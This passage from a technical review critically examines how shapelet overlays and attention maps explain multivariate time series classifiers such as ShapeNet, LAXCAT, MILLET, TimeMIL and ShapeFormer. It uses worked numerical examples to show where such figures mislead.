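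With either distance penalty, anyone can measure how far a finished shapelet is from the nearest training segment, and a figure could include that distance. It is zero only if the shapelet is copied from a segment and never changed. *ShapeFormer* (Le, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses shapelets in a transformer that start as real segments, but training can change them. Neither penalty uses class labels, so the nearest segment may come from the wrong class. Wang and colleagues also point out that a shapelet can resemble the data well and still be useless for classification.

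### When the model's pattern cannot be drawn

Suehiro, Hatano and colleagues (2020), in *Theory and Algorithms for Shapelet-based Multiple-Instance Learning*, build each shapelet from several training segments. They measure the similarity between a training segment z and an input segment x with a Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 when the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. A shapelet's score for x is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the classifier uses the highest score over all the segments of the input.

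In general, no single curve has a similarity to every possible segment that equals this score. Suehiro and colleagues therefore plot the training segments that make up the shapelets, each where it lies closest to the series. They acknowledge that the plot "does not exactly interpret the final hypothesis".

A small example shows how misleading the placement can be. Suppose a shapelet's score is 0.6 times the similarity to z₁ minus 0.4 times the similarity to z₂:

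| Position in the series | Similarity to z₁ | Similarity to z₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Step 60 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.38 |

Both training segments fit best at step 10, so the plot draws them there, but the classifier uses the segment at step 60. Suehiro and colleagues avoid this problem with another kind of plot. For each shapelet, it colours the highest-scoring input segment and prints the shapelet's contribution to the decision. These locations and numbers come straight from the classifier's calculation, but they do not show the shape that the classifier compares with the segment.

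### Patterns in one variable or in all of them

With several variables, a shapelet method must also specify whether a shapelet covers one variable or more, and whether its parts must match at the same time. *A Shapelet Transform for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Bostrom and Bagnall, 2017) compares three versions. An independent shapelet comes from one variable and is compared only with that variable in other recordings. Shapelet_D takes the same time interval from all the variables and slides it along as a block, so every variable must match at the same position. Shapelet_I uses the same kind of block but finds the best position for each variable separately.

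Consider two motion sensors, one for lifting the arm and one for turning the wrist. In class A both record a peak of (0, 2, 0) at the same moment. In class B they record the same two peaks three seconds apart, and both traces are otherwise flat. Without any rescaling, the smallest distances are:

| Version | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, one shapelet per sensor | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
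| Shapelet_I | 0 | 0 |
| Shapelet_D | 0 | 2 |

Only Shapelet_D can tell the classes apart, because in class B, whenever one peak is aligned, the other sensor's part of the shapelet lies over a flat stretch. Independent shapelets give the same distances whether the peaks occur together or at different times. A figure of them could still highlight both peaks at the same moment in a class A recording, which would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the classifier had detected that they coincided. The same is true of the single-variable shapelets in the Shapelet Bottleneck Model.

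Shapelet_D has the opposite weakness, because it always includes every variable, even one that records only noise. The number of coloured traces in a figure therefore depends on which version the researchers chose before training and doesn't show how many variables matter. Independent shapelets were significantly less accurate than Shapelet_D over the 16 datasets on which Bostrom and Bagnall could finish a full search within a week. This is a reason to try blocks of variables, but it doesn't show which variables a particular dataset needs.

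Learning a weight for each variable is a compromise between using one variable and using all of them. Kidger and colleagues' model multiplies the differences in each variable by that variable's weight before adding them up. They tested it on one-second recordings of spoken words, described by 40 variables that run roughly from low to high frequencies. The weights were relatively large for the first 15 variables and much smaller for the other 25, which is consistent with lower frequencies mattering more for telling words apart. Kidger and colleagues had first rescaled all 40 variables to the same mean and variance. They did not do this for their UEA datasets, where a large weight may only compensate for a variable measured on a small scale.

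### ShapeNet: one space for all candidates

Candidates from different variables may have different lengths, which makes them hard to compare directly. *ShapeNet* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to convert every candidate, whatever its length or variable, into a vector of fixed size. Each training example combines an anchor segment with groups of similar and dissimilar segments. The network learns to place the similar segments near the anchor and the dissimilar ones farther away, while keeping each group compact.

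ShapeNet then groups the vectors into 200 clusters and scores the candidates nearest the cluster centres. Half the score depends on the size of the candidate's cluster and half on its distance from the other clusters. By default, the 50 candidates with the highest scores become the shapelets. ShapeNet computes each recording's distance to the original segments behind these vectors, always within the same variable. A linear support vector machine learns to classify the recordings from those distances.

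The final shapelets are real segments, so the resemblance problem does not arise. But the selection score, unlike information gain, ignores the class labels and favours segments that are common and different from one another. Being one of the 50 therefore doesn't show that a segment distinguishes any class, and a reader has to look at the classifier's weights for that evidence.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method on BasicMotions with two shapelets, one from acceleration along the x-axis and one from rotation around the z-axis. The distance to the rotation shapelet separates badminton from the other activities, and the distance to the acceleration shapelet separates walking and running from the rest. Standing and badminton have similar distances to the acceleration shapelet, which they attribute to players standing still while they wait for the shuttlecock. They also say that the choice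 of these two variables "shows the differing importance of the variables", but this does not follow, because another variable may contain the same information.

### Two nearly identical variables

Suppose two accelerometers, u and v, sit side by side on the same wrist and record almost the same signal. A program takes the same time interval from each as a candidate shapelet and computes the distances to six training recordings:

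| Recording | Class | Distance in u | Distance in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 2 | A | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | A | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 4 | B | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | B | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| 6 | B | 1.60 | 1.62 |

Both candidates separate the classes perfectly and have the highest possible information gain, 1 bit. If the program breaks the tie by the gap between recordings 3 and 4, it picks v, whose gap is 0.52, over u, whose gap is 0.50. If noise had changed recording 4's distance in v from 1.13 to 1.10, the program would have picked u.

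A decision tree that splits on the distance in v ignores u. Replacing u with a flat line would change none of its predictions, so a figure that highlights only v is correct about this tree. But u also contains information about the class. If an engineer removed v and retrained the tree, it would split on u and classify these six recordings just as well. The engineer could therefore remove either sensor, although a reader of the figure might conclude that only u is dispensable.

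If a linear classifier uses both distances, its score depends almost entirely on the sum of their weights, because the distances are nearly equal. Weights of −2 and 0 give nearly the same predictions as −1 and −1, or 0 and −2. A penalty on squared weights, as in LTS and a standard linear support vector machine, favours −1 and −1. Each sensor then looks half as important as the signal they share, and both could be left out of a figure that shows only the largest weights.

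ShapeNet is likely to hide the duplicate by selecting only one of the two segments. The same network converts candidates from both sensors into vectors, so nearly identical segments get nearly identical vectors and usually fall into the same cluster, and the selection score favors variety. In BasicMotions, all six variables come from one watch worn on the wrist, and several may respond to the same swing or stride. To find out whether x-axis acceleration is needed, one would have to remove it, repeat the selection and training, and see whether accuracy falls.

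## How does an attention map point to variables and time intervals?

Kidger and colleagues' shapelet model learns one weight per variable and uses the same weights for every recording. A network with attention computes new weights for each recording, so its attention map can highlight an early swing in one badminton recording and a late swing in another.

### From scores to a weighted sum

Attention operates on feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that earlier layers compute from parts of the input. Suppose a network has turned three segments of a recording into the vectors c₁, c₂ and c₃. A small scoring network, which trains together with everything else, gives them the scores 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

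a₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

and likewise for a₂ and a₃. The weights here are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network mixes the vectors in these proportions,

z = 0.67c₁ + 0.24c₂ + 0.09c₃

and its later layers classify the mixture z.

Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores within a recording. The weights always sum to 1, so the map for someone standing still has the same total weight as the map for someone playing a match. The formula does not involve the classes, so each recording has one map rather than separate maps for badminton and walking.

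### LAXCAT: a weight for each variable in each interval

The network that keeps variables and time apart most clearly is LAXCAT, which Hsieh, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Explainable Multivariate Time Series Classification*. It processes a recording in four steps:

1. Each variable i has its own convolutional layer, which computes a feature vector c(i,t) for every interval t.
2. Within each interval, the variables receive weights α that sum to 1, and the network mixes their vectors: h(t) = α(1,t)c(1,t) + α(2,t)c(2,t) + …
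3. The intervals receive weights β that sum to 1, and the network mixes again: z = β(1)h(1) + β(2)h(2) + …
4. A feed-forward network turns z into a label.

The weight of variable i in interval t is α(i,t) × β(t), and the attention map plots this product in one cell for each variable and interval. In a BasicMotions recording, starting a 20-step interval every 10 steps would give 9 intervals and 54 cells, with an average weight of 0.019 per cell.

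Each cell of the map corresponds to exactly one variable and one interval. The vector for x-axis acceleration in steps 41 to 60, for example, depends only on those 20 values. But its weight also depends on the other variables in that interval, because the scoring network combines the features of all the variables into a single vector and computes every variable's score from it. A burst in a rotation variable can therefore raise the weight of an acceleration variable. In principle, the network could use the rotation variable only to adjust the weights of other variables. The map would then give rotation a weight near zero, although changing the rotation values would change the prediction.

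Hsieh and colleagues examined the maps in three case studies. For the first, they generated recordings of three noisy curves (a cosine, a sine and an exponential) over 50 steps and added a square wave to the cosine in half of the recordings. They show one example map from each class. Both maps put most of the weight on the cosine, in the interval that covers the wave's location, even though one of the recordings has no wave. At best, such a map shows which part of the recording the network uses to detect a wave, but it doesn't show whether the network detected one.

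LAXCAT put 10.9% of its total attention weight on the cosine during the wave, compared with 7.9% for IMV-LSTM, an earlier network with attention. This is better, but if the wave covered a third of the series, spreading the weight evenly over all cells would give 11.1%.

For the second case study, Hsieh and colleagues used a day of hourly weather and pollution readings from Beijing to predict the next morning's level of fine particles (PM2.5) in one of six categories. LAXCAT gave high weights to wind direction, wind speed and past pollution. Hsieh and colleagues cite research showing that wind is critical to how pollution moves between Beijing and its surroundings. But IMV-LSTM ranked past pollution first, and a third network, DARNN, gave more weight to dew point, snow and rain. LAXCAT predicted the correct category on 51% of days, IMV-LSTM on 48% and DARNN on 41%. If an expert found LAXCAT's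 weights the most sensible, that would be evidence only that they are plausible.

On the same data, replacing LAXCAT's variable weights with a plain average reduced its accuracy from 50.7% to 40.4%, and replacing the interval weights the same way reduced it to 41.7%. Unequal weighting therefore improves accuracy over the whole dataset, but these results do not show that the darkest cells in a particular map decided that recording's label.

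The third case study looks the most convincing. People rested for two seconds and then opened and closed their left or right fist for two seconds, while 15 electrodes recorded their brain activity. LAXCAT identified the correct hand in 87% of recordings. In maps from two people, the weight was mainly on the right side of the brain for left-hand movements and on the left side for right-hand movements, as expected, because each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body. The weights were also highest after the movement began.

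The percentages for the dataset are much weaker. Hsieh and colleagues counted attention weight as correct if it fell on the seven electrodes nearest the motor cortex after the movement began. LAXCAT's share was 24.2%, IMV-LSTM's 22.1% and DARNN's 19.9%. Spreading the weight evenly would score 23.3%, because the target area covers seven of 15 electrodes for half of the recording. LAXCAT barely beat that, and the other two scored below it. Either the printed maps are unusually clear examples or their colours exaggerate small differences.

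### Weight is not contribution

Even a perfectly accurate map of the weights leaves out what the network multiplies them by. Suppose a classifier computes the score for "badminton" as w · z, a weighted sum of the values in z. Since z is itself a weighted sum of the cells' vectors, the score splits exactly into one term per cell:

w · z = α(1,1)β(1) × [w · c(1,1)] + α(2,1)β(1) × [w · c(2,1)] + …

The quantity in square brackets is the cell's class evidence, meaning the score that its vector would get by itself. It can be large or small, positive or negative. Here is an example with two variables and two intervals:

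| Cell | Weight | Evidence for "badminton" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, steps 41–60 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| Rotation, steps 41–60 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| Acceleration, steps 61–80 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | −0.5 | −0.070 |
| Rotation, steps 61–80 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 3 | 0.180 |

The score is 0.214. An attention map would show the acceleration burst in steps 41 to 60 in the darkest colour and leave the later rotation almost white, but the rotation contributes more than three times as much to the score as the burst. The map would not show that the later acceleration counts against badminton.

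Anyone with the trained model could plot the last column instead, provided the classifier is a weighted sum. LAXCAT's classifier is a feed-forward network with a hidden layer of 8, 16 or 32 nodes, and a typical hidden node outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Suppose a node receives the total above and outputs only the part that exceeds 0.2, which is 0.014. Dropping either the acceleration term of 0.056 or the rotation term of 0.180 brings the total below the threshold, so the output falls to zero in both cases. In LAXCAT, weight times vector therefore describes exactly how the network composes z, but the class score cannot be divided among the cells as exactly. Replacing the hidden layer with a linear one would fix this but might reduce accuracy.

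### Scoring every time step

Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, designed a family of classifiers, MILLET, that avoids this problem. In multiple instance learning, a label applies to a collection of items, and the model has to work out which items justify it. Here the collection is the series and the items are its time steps. An existing convolutional network, such as InceptionTime, first computes a vector for each step. A linear classifier then gives each step j a score y(j) for every class, and a small attention network gives it a weight a(j). The method that Early and colleagues propose for combining them is called conjunctive pooling:

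class score = [a(1)y(1) + a(2)y(2) + …] / T

Each product is the step's contribution, and the class score is exactly the sum of these contributions divided by T. A sigmoid function sets each weight independently between 0 and 1, so the weights need not sum to 1 as softmax weights do.

In the more common attention pooling, the network takes the weighted average of the vectors first and then classifies it. With a linear classifier, this gives the same class scores as conjunctive pooling for the same weights and vectors, apart from a constant term. The main difference is that a map of attention pooling usually shows the weights alone, while a map of conjunctive pooling shows the weights multiplied by the class scores.

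Early and colleagues compared the maps on WebTraffic, a synthetic dataset of web traffic over one week, with 1,008 time steps. Nine of its ten classes have a known disturbance, such as a peak or a cutoff, usually in one window. A measure called NDCG checks whether the highest-ranked steps fall where the disturbance is, and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. These are the results with InceptionTime:

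| How the network combines the steps | What the map plots | Accuracy | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | Weight | 93.6% | 0.420 |
| Conjunctive pooling | Weight × class score | 94.0% | 0.694 |
| Average of class scores, no attention | Class score | 93.8% | 0.704 |
| Average of vectors, no attention | Class score | 93.4% | 0.707 |

The weights alone did far worse than the other three maps, even though all the networks were about equally accurate. The two networks without attention did slightly better than conjunctive pooling, so the class scores, rather than the weights, probably account for most of conjunctive pooling's success. Early and colleagues suggest that conjunctive pooling did slightly worse because its maps are sparse and may mark only part of a window. For a cutoff, for example, the map mainly highlights the start and end.

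A plot of contributions can also show evidence against a class. In a recording of a washing machine's electricity use, the map marked some short spikes as evidence against "washing machine". Spikes of that size are typical of tumble dryers in the same dataset. An attention map could only have shown whether the spikes had high or low weight. MILLET also produces a separate map for each class, which helps to explain errors. The classifier labelled some WebTraffic series with a peak as "normal", and the map for "peak" showed positive evidence at the peak, but not enough to change the outcome.

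*SEA-Net*, from October 2026, keeps the product of weight and class score but changes how the network uses it. Conjunctive pooling gives each step one weight for all classes, so SEA-Net computes a separate weight for each class. Averaging over the whole series can also hide a brief signal. If ten of 1,008 steps have evidence of 5 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.05. SEA-Net's main version averages only the steps with the most evidence for each class. If it uses the top tenth, or 101 steps, the average is 0.50.

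In single training runs, keeping a tenth of the steps instead of all of them raised NDCG on WebTraffic from 0.722 to 0.755. But the map includes the evidence of every step, even those that the network left out of the average. Steps with negative evidence are the most likely to be left out, so a step can appear to count against a class when it had no effect on that class's score.

The location of the evidence is also less precise than in LAXCAT. SEA-Net's encoder stacks six blocks of convolutions, and its widest filter spans 353 steps. The spans of successive blocks add up, so the evidence at step 500 may come partly from values hundreds of steps away. MILLET and SEA-Net also handle only single-variable series. Early and colleagues acknowledge that an extension to several variables would have to account for the variable in its explanations. If the first layer merged all six variables of BasicMotions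 into one vector per step, the map could highlight steps 41 to 60 but could not show which variables mattered.

### Queries, keys and values

Transformers use self-attention, in which each part of the input, called a token, computes its own weighted sum over all the tokens. A token can stand for a time step, a patch of several steps or, as in ShapeFormer, a comparison with a shapelet. The network multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score that token i gives to token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √d, where d is the length of the key. Softmax turns i's scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the values updates i's vector. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V:

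Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For example, if d is 4 and a query has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with three keys, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With 100 tokens, the weights form a 100-by-100 matrix in which each row belongs to one token and sums to 1.

A classifier needs a single vector, and many transformers add a class token to supply it. This extra token corresponds to no part of the recording and collects information from the other tokens through its row of attention weights. *TimeMIL* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses this design for multivariate series. InceptionTime's convolutional layers compute one vector per time step, two transformer layers update these vectors, and only the class token goes on to the classifier. The attention map is the class token's row, with one weight per time step.

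Chen and colleagues present maps for three datasets, one synthetic and two real, that they say accurately locate the patterns of interest. Their method averaged 77.4% accuracy over 26 datasets in the UEA archive, compared with 74.6% for conjunctive pooling, but its map is less informative. The map shows weights, so a dark band could be evidence for the predicted class, evidence against it or neither. It also covers only time, because each step has a single vector for all its variables, and Chen and colleagues list the handling of information across variables as future work. Their implementation approximates self-attention to save computing time, so the weights in the formula may differ slightly from the ones the network used.

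### From many matrices to one picture

A transformer layer usually has several heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with different trained matrices. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, trained transformers with two layers of 8 or 16 heads, or five layers of six. Even the smallest produces 16 attention matrices for each recording. To combine these, they take either the maximum or the sum over the heads at each matrix position, then do the same over the layers. A final maximum or sum reduces the resulting matrix to one number per time step.

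Taking the maximum across heads can rank time steps differently from taking the sum. Suppose one head gives step 10 a weight of 0.7 and step 60 a weight of 0.3, while another head gives them 0 and 0.5. The maximum ranks step 10 first (0.7 against 0.5), but the sum ranks step 60 first (0.8 against 0.7). Neither rule accounts for how much the later layers use each head, and Schwenke and Atzmueller concede that their simple rules do not adequately reflect those layers' calculations.

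They use the result to simplify recordings. Their program keeps the steps with high values, replaces each stretch of medium values with a single point and drops the rest, filling the gaps by interpolation. It then trains a new model on the simplified recordings. On average over 170 runs with one pair of thresholds, using the maximum throughout removed 80% of the steps and reduced accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, while using the sum throughout removed 97% and reduced accuracy by 12.6 points. In the 38 runs where the transformer had been more than 75% accurate, accuracy fell by 10.2 points with the maximum and 26.6 points with the sum.

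These results show how much information about the class remains in the steps that the program keeps. They don't show how the original model uses that information, because the new model may use it differently. Neighbouring steps also tend to carry similar information, so a random selection of steps might preserve much of the accuracy.

To get a global picture of each class, Schwenke and Atzmueller first convert the measurements into three or five symbols, ordered from low to high. They then add up the attention weights for each symbol at each position across all training recordings of the class. In a synthetic class with a slowly falling trend, the high symbols have most of their weight near the start and the low symbols near the end. The resulting table shows what is typical of a class, which may not be what distinguishes it from other classes, so they also tried a version that subtracts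 weight for patterns common in those other classes.

They also compared the combined matrices of separately trained transformers. When they used sums and looked only at the more accurate models, the average distance between two models' matrices for the same recording was 3.86. Within one model, the average distance was 3.75 between recordings of the same class and 4.34 between recordings of different classes. Retraining a transformer therefore changed a recording's matrix about as much as switching to another recording of the same class. The models may really have relied on different steps, but a matrix from one model is weak evidence of which steps another would use.

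Stacking layers causes a further problem, because a token in a later layer no longer represents only its own part of the input. Suppose that in the first layer, token 10 takes 30% of its new vector from itself and 70% from token 60, while token 60 keeps only its own information. In the second layer, the class token gives a weight of 0.9 to token 10 and 0.1 to token 60:

| Time step | Weight in the second layer | Share of the original information |
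|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73 |

A map of the second layer would highlight step 10, although nearly three-quarters of the information came from step 60. Adding the two layers' matrices would not recover these shares, and multiplying them would do so only because this example leaves out everything except the attention weights. In the transformers that Schwenke and Atzmueller trained, each layer also adds its input back to its output and passes the result through a feed-forward network, which can strengthen the information from one step and suppress that from another.

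## What does the ShapeFormer case study show?

ShapeFormer, a classifier Le and colleagues presented in 2024, combines shapelets with attention. Each token represents a comparison between one shapelet and the recording, and self-attention mixes these comparisons. To interpret the network's results, they published two pictures of one BasicMotions recording, an overlay of six shapelets and an attention map of all 40. Whether these pictures explain the recording's label depends on how the network uses the shapelets to assign the label.

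Zuo, Li and colleagues had earlier used segments as transformer tokens in *SVP-T*. They group the segments of each variable into clusters and feed the transformer the segments nearest the cluster centres, 900 by default. Clustering finds common segments and ignores the class labels. Le and colleagues instead look for segments that distinguish the classes, and use only ten per class for BasicMotions.

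### Choosing 40 shapelets

A full search of the BasicMotions training data would examine more than a million candidates. ShapeFormer avoids this by considering only segments that begin and end at "perceptually important points", which are roughly the corners of the curve. The program marks the first and last steps of a series, draws a straight line between them and marks the step farthest from the line. It then draws lines between neighbouring marked steps, again marks the step farthest from its line, and repeats this until it has marked a fifth of all the steps. Each time it marks a step, every run of three consecutive marked steps that includes the new one becomes a candidate, from the first of the three to the last.

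Take a nine-step series that is flat except for a peak at step 5: (0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0). It is too short for the one-fifth limit, but it shows the procedure:

| Newly marked step | All marked steps | New candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 5, 9 | Steps 1–9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 9 | Steps 1–5 and 4–9 |
| 6 | 1, 4, 5, 6, 9 | Steps 4–6 and 5–9 |

The third round isolates the peak. The first candidate is always the whole series, so a ShapeFormer shapelet can be much longer than a single stride or swing.

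In BasicMotions, the program marks 20 steps in each variable of each recording, which produces at most 51 candidates per variable, or 12,240 for the 40 training recordings. This is about 1% of the full number. Average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.4% as Le and colleagues increased the share of marked steps from 5% to 20%, then stayed the same up to 50%, so marking more than 20% does not seem to help.

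The program then computes each candidate's smallest distance to every training recording. It uses the complexity-invariant distance, which multiplies the Euclidean distance by a correction factor if one segment is more jagged than the other. It ranks the candidates by information gain and keeps the best ten from each class's recordings. A "walking" shapelet is therefore a segment from a walking recording that separates the classes well.

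A walking shapelet's high rank does not guarantee that it separates walking from the other three activities. Le and colleagues do not specify whether the program compares one class with the rest or all four classes at once. If it compares all four, a segment that fits both walking and running, but neither standing nor badminton, would gain 1 bit. It would rank above a segment that fits only walking, because isolating the ten walking recordings from the other thirty gains at most 0.811 bits. The published algorithm also does not discard overlapping candidates, unlike Lines and colleagues' shapelet transform, so several of the ten walking shapelets could be versions of the same stride.

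### From shapelets to a label

ShapeFormer classifies a recording in two parallel branches. The shapelet branch works as follows:

1. For each shapelet S, the network finds the best-fit subsequence I in the same variable. It searches up to w steps on either side of the position where S originally occurred.
2. It converts both segments into vectors of 128 numbers and subtracts one from the other. The result, U = P_I(I) − P_S(S), is the difference feature. P_I and P_S are projectors, which multiply a segment by trained weights.
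3. It adds three position embeddings to U, which are trained vectors for the shapelet's start, end and variable.
4. Self-attention with 16 heads mixes the 40 resulting tokens.
5. The network keeps only the first token, which belongs to the shapelet with the highest information gain. This token serves as the class token.

The other branch, which does not use shapelets, starts with a convolutional layer that slides filters eight steps long over the recording. A second convolutional layer combines the variables. Another attention module mixes the resulting tokens, and the network averages them into one vector of 32 numbers. A final linear layer computes the class scores from the concatenated outputs of both branches.

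Step 3 uses the position the shapelet came from, even if the best match lies elsewhere. Le and colleagues tried both positions on five datasets, and the shapelet's own position gave higher accuracy on all five. They suggest that a fixed position is easier to learn from than one that changes with every recording. This matters for explanations because the position embeddings are the same for every recording, so the shapelet branch never receives the location of the match.

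In many datasets, the search window limits where the match can be. For BasicMotions, however, Le and colleagues set w to 100, the full length of a recording. A shapelet from the first two seconds can match in the last two, and its token would still carry the embedding for the first two seconds. The highlighted band could therefore move without changing the shapelet branch's output, as in the Shapelet Bottleneck Model. This follows from the equations, but Le and colleagues did not test it.

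### The published pictures

Le and colleagues randomly selected one walking recording from the training set and overlaid the top three walking shapelets and three random shapelets from other classes, each next to its best-fit subsequence. They point out that the shapelets come from different variables and different parts of the recording, and that the walking shapelets tend to resemble their best-fit subsequences more closely than the others do.

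The second picture is a heat map of the attention weights among all 40 shapelets. Le and colleagues report that attention scores are generally higher between shapelets of the same class. They single out two walking shapelets, S20 and S23, and attribute their high attention scores to small difference features. They believe the higher scores let the model focus on relationships within a class, and that this improves its performance.

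The overlay is good evidence of where ShapeFormer gets its patterns. They come from more than one sensor and more than one moment, and a reader can see the segments that ShapeFormer compares, which a list of variable weights could not show.

The closer fit of the walking shapelets is less informative than it looks. The program chose these shapelets because their distances to the training recordings separated the classes, and Le and colleagues then displayed them on a training recording. That recording may even be the source of one of them. If it was picked at random from the ten walking recordings in the training set, the chance that it supplied at least one of the three displayed walking shapelets is between 10% and 30%, depending on how many recordings the three came from. Le and colleagues also compared the top three walking shapelets with random shapelets from the other classes. Comparing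 the top three from each class on a test recording would have been fairer.

More importantly, the program could have drawn a similar overlay before the network was trained, since selecting and matching the original segments requires only the training data and their labels. A good fit therefore shows which segments differ between the classes, but not which ones the network uses to classify a series.

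Training may also have changed the shapelets, since it minimizes only the classification error, without a penalty like the one Kidger and colleagues use to keep shapelets close to the data. A trained shapelet keeps the class, position and variable of the original segment even if its shape has changed. Le and colleagues do not report how much the six displayed shapelets changed, or whether their final shapes still have the high information gain that ranked them at the top.

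### Which attention weights reach the output?

Both axes of the heat map list shapelets. A dark cell in row 20 and column 23 means that token 23 contributes a large share of token 20's new vector. It does not mean that the network attends to step 20 or step 23 of the recording. To connect the cell with the recording, a reader would have to look up each shapelet's best-fit subsequence, which the map does not show.

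Most of the map may also have no effect on the label. It has 40 × 40 = 1,600 weights, but the shapelet branch outputs only the first token. In the last attention layer, the first row determines how the branch mixes the shapelets, and the network discards the vectors produced by the other 39 rows. If there is only one layer, as the equations suggest, 1,560 of the 1,600 weights don't affect the output. If there are several, the other rows in earlier layers can matter because they change the tokens that the first token later draws on.

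The numbering suggests that the walking shapelets' rows are among the discarded ones. Le and colleagues say that S20 and S23 both belong to walking. This fits a numbering that starts at 0 and goes class by class, with ten shapelets per class, so that walking has S20 to S29. If the tokens follow the same order, the first one comes from a different activity. In a one-layer network, the strong attention between S20 and S23 would then not affect the label. The first token's attention weights on S20 and S23 would affect it, but Le and colleagues do not discuss them.

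A block of high attention within each class could still appear in the unused rows. All rows share the same query and key matrices, so tokens with similar vectors tend to produce similar rows. Shapelets of one class may have similar vectors because they come from the same variable or the same part of a recording, which gives them similar position embeddings. The block might then look much the same for a recording from another class, such as someone running, and a second heat map would test this. Le and colleagues also do not say how they combined the 16 heads into one picture. That choice can change which cells look important, as it did when Schwenke and Atzmueller used the maximum instead of the sum.

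### Does a small difference attract attention?

Le and colleagues' explanation of the attention map depends on close matches getting high attention. The equations do not guarantee that a close match gives a small difference feature, or that a small difference feature gets a high attention weight.

The first half fails if the two projectors differ, and their separate subscripts imply that they do. Suppose the shapelet is (0, 2, 0), P_S returns its middle value, and P_I returns twice the middle value of the input segment. A perfect match then has a difference feature of 4 − 2 = 2. A peak of half the height, (0, 1, 0), is a worse match but has a smaller difference feature, 2 − 2 = 0.

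For the second half, consider tokens that are single numbers. Suppose the class token's query is 2, each key equals its token, and the position embeddings are zero. Leaving out the weight that the class token gives to itself, the attention weights for three other shapelets are:

| Shapelet | Difference feature | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.14 |
| B | 1.0 | 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 | 0.84 |
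| C | −1.0 | 2 × (−1.0) = −2.0 | 0.02 |

Shapelet A has by far the smallest difference feature, but shapelet B gets six times as much attention. The attention score is a product of the query and the key, so a feature near zero gets a score near zero. Any feature that points in the same direction as the query gets a higher score.

Position embeddings can reverse the order without any change in the match. If A's embedding is 1.5 instead of 0, its token becomes 1.6, its score 3.2 and its weight 0.77. Someone looking at the map might attribute the high weight to A's close match, but it comes from the constant embedding. If the match then gets worse, so that A's difference feature rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the weight increases to 0.88.

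Training could still produce matrices that give close matches more attention, and S20 and S23 may be examples. But two shapelets in one recording are too few to establish a link between closeness and attention. Plotting the size of the difference feature against the attention weight for all 40 shapelets and all 40 test recordings would show whether there is one.

An experiment by Le and colleagues gives a further reason for doubt. They replaced the subtraction in step 2 with the Euclidean or Manhattan distance between the two vectors. Both versions still ranked above SVP-T in accuracy, but subtraction ranked highest. They attribute this to the direction of the difference, which a distance discards. If they are right, the network uses both the direction and the size of the difference between a segment and the shapelet. An overlay described as "this pattern is present" leaves out the direction.

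### The branch outside the figure

Neither picture includes the convolutional branch, which receives all six variables over all 100 steps, so neither shows how much that branch influences the classification. If the students had worn the faulty watch from the first section, the branch might have learned to recognise badminton by the constant offset in the rotation variable, and the overlay of shapelets would look the same.

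InterpGN combines shapelets with a deep network. Lee and colleagues argue that the deep network cannot provide interpretability because it processes the whole series. The same reasoning applies to ShapeFormer, which does not even have a gate value like InterpGN's.

Le and colleagues' experiments show that the convolutional branch can matter a great deal. They varied the size of its output vector and measured accuracy on InsectWingbeat, a ten-class dataset, and on the first ten datasets in the UEA archive, which include BasicMotions:

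| Size of the convolutional branch's output | InsectWingbeat | Average of the first ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (the default) | 0.314 | 0.864 |
| 64 | 0.500 | 0.852 |
| 128 | 0.634 | 0.844 |
| 256 | 0.704 | 0.831 |

Widening ShapeFormer's convolutional branch more than doubled its accuracy on InsectWingbeat. The shapelets alone evidently did not supply enough information on that dataset, and a figure of them would omit much of what the wider network uses. The same change slightly reduced average accuracy on the other ten datasets. Le and colleagues recommend tuning the branch's size for each dataset when performance on that dataset matters most. Two ShapeFormers could therefore have similar shapelet figures but rely on their convolutional branches to very different degrees.

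Other experiments suggest that shapelets are useful. Le and colleagues trained each branch on its own on the same ten datasets. The convolutional branch alone ranked below SVP-T in accuracy, the shapelet branch alone ranked above it, and the two together ranked highest. Le and colleagues also tried replacing the shapelets with random segments and with common segments like SVP-T's. The shapelets gave higher accuracy on all five datasets tested, but AtrialFibrillation has only 15 test recordings, so a single recording changes its accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

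With both branches, ShapeFormer had the best average rank (2.5) of 13 methods over the 30 UEA datasets, and it had or tied for the highest accuracy on 15 of them. Its lead over the runner-up, an attention network called WHEN with an average rank of 3.1, was not statistically significant.

These comparisons are good evidence that class-specific segments help a transformer classify time series. But Le and colleagues trained the compared networks separately and measured accuracy over entire datasets, so the comparisons don't show how much the shapelet branch contributed to the label of the displayed walking recording. On an easy dataset, either branch alone might be enough to classify a recording correctly.

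### Many ways to classify BasicMotions

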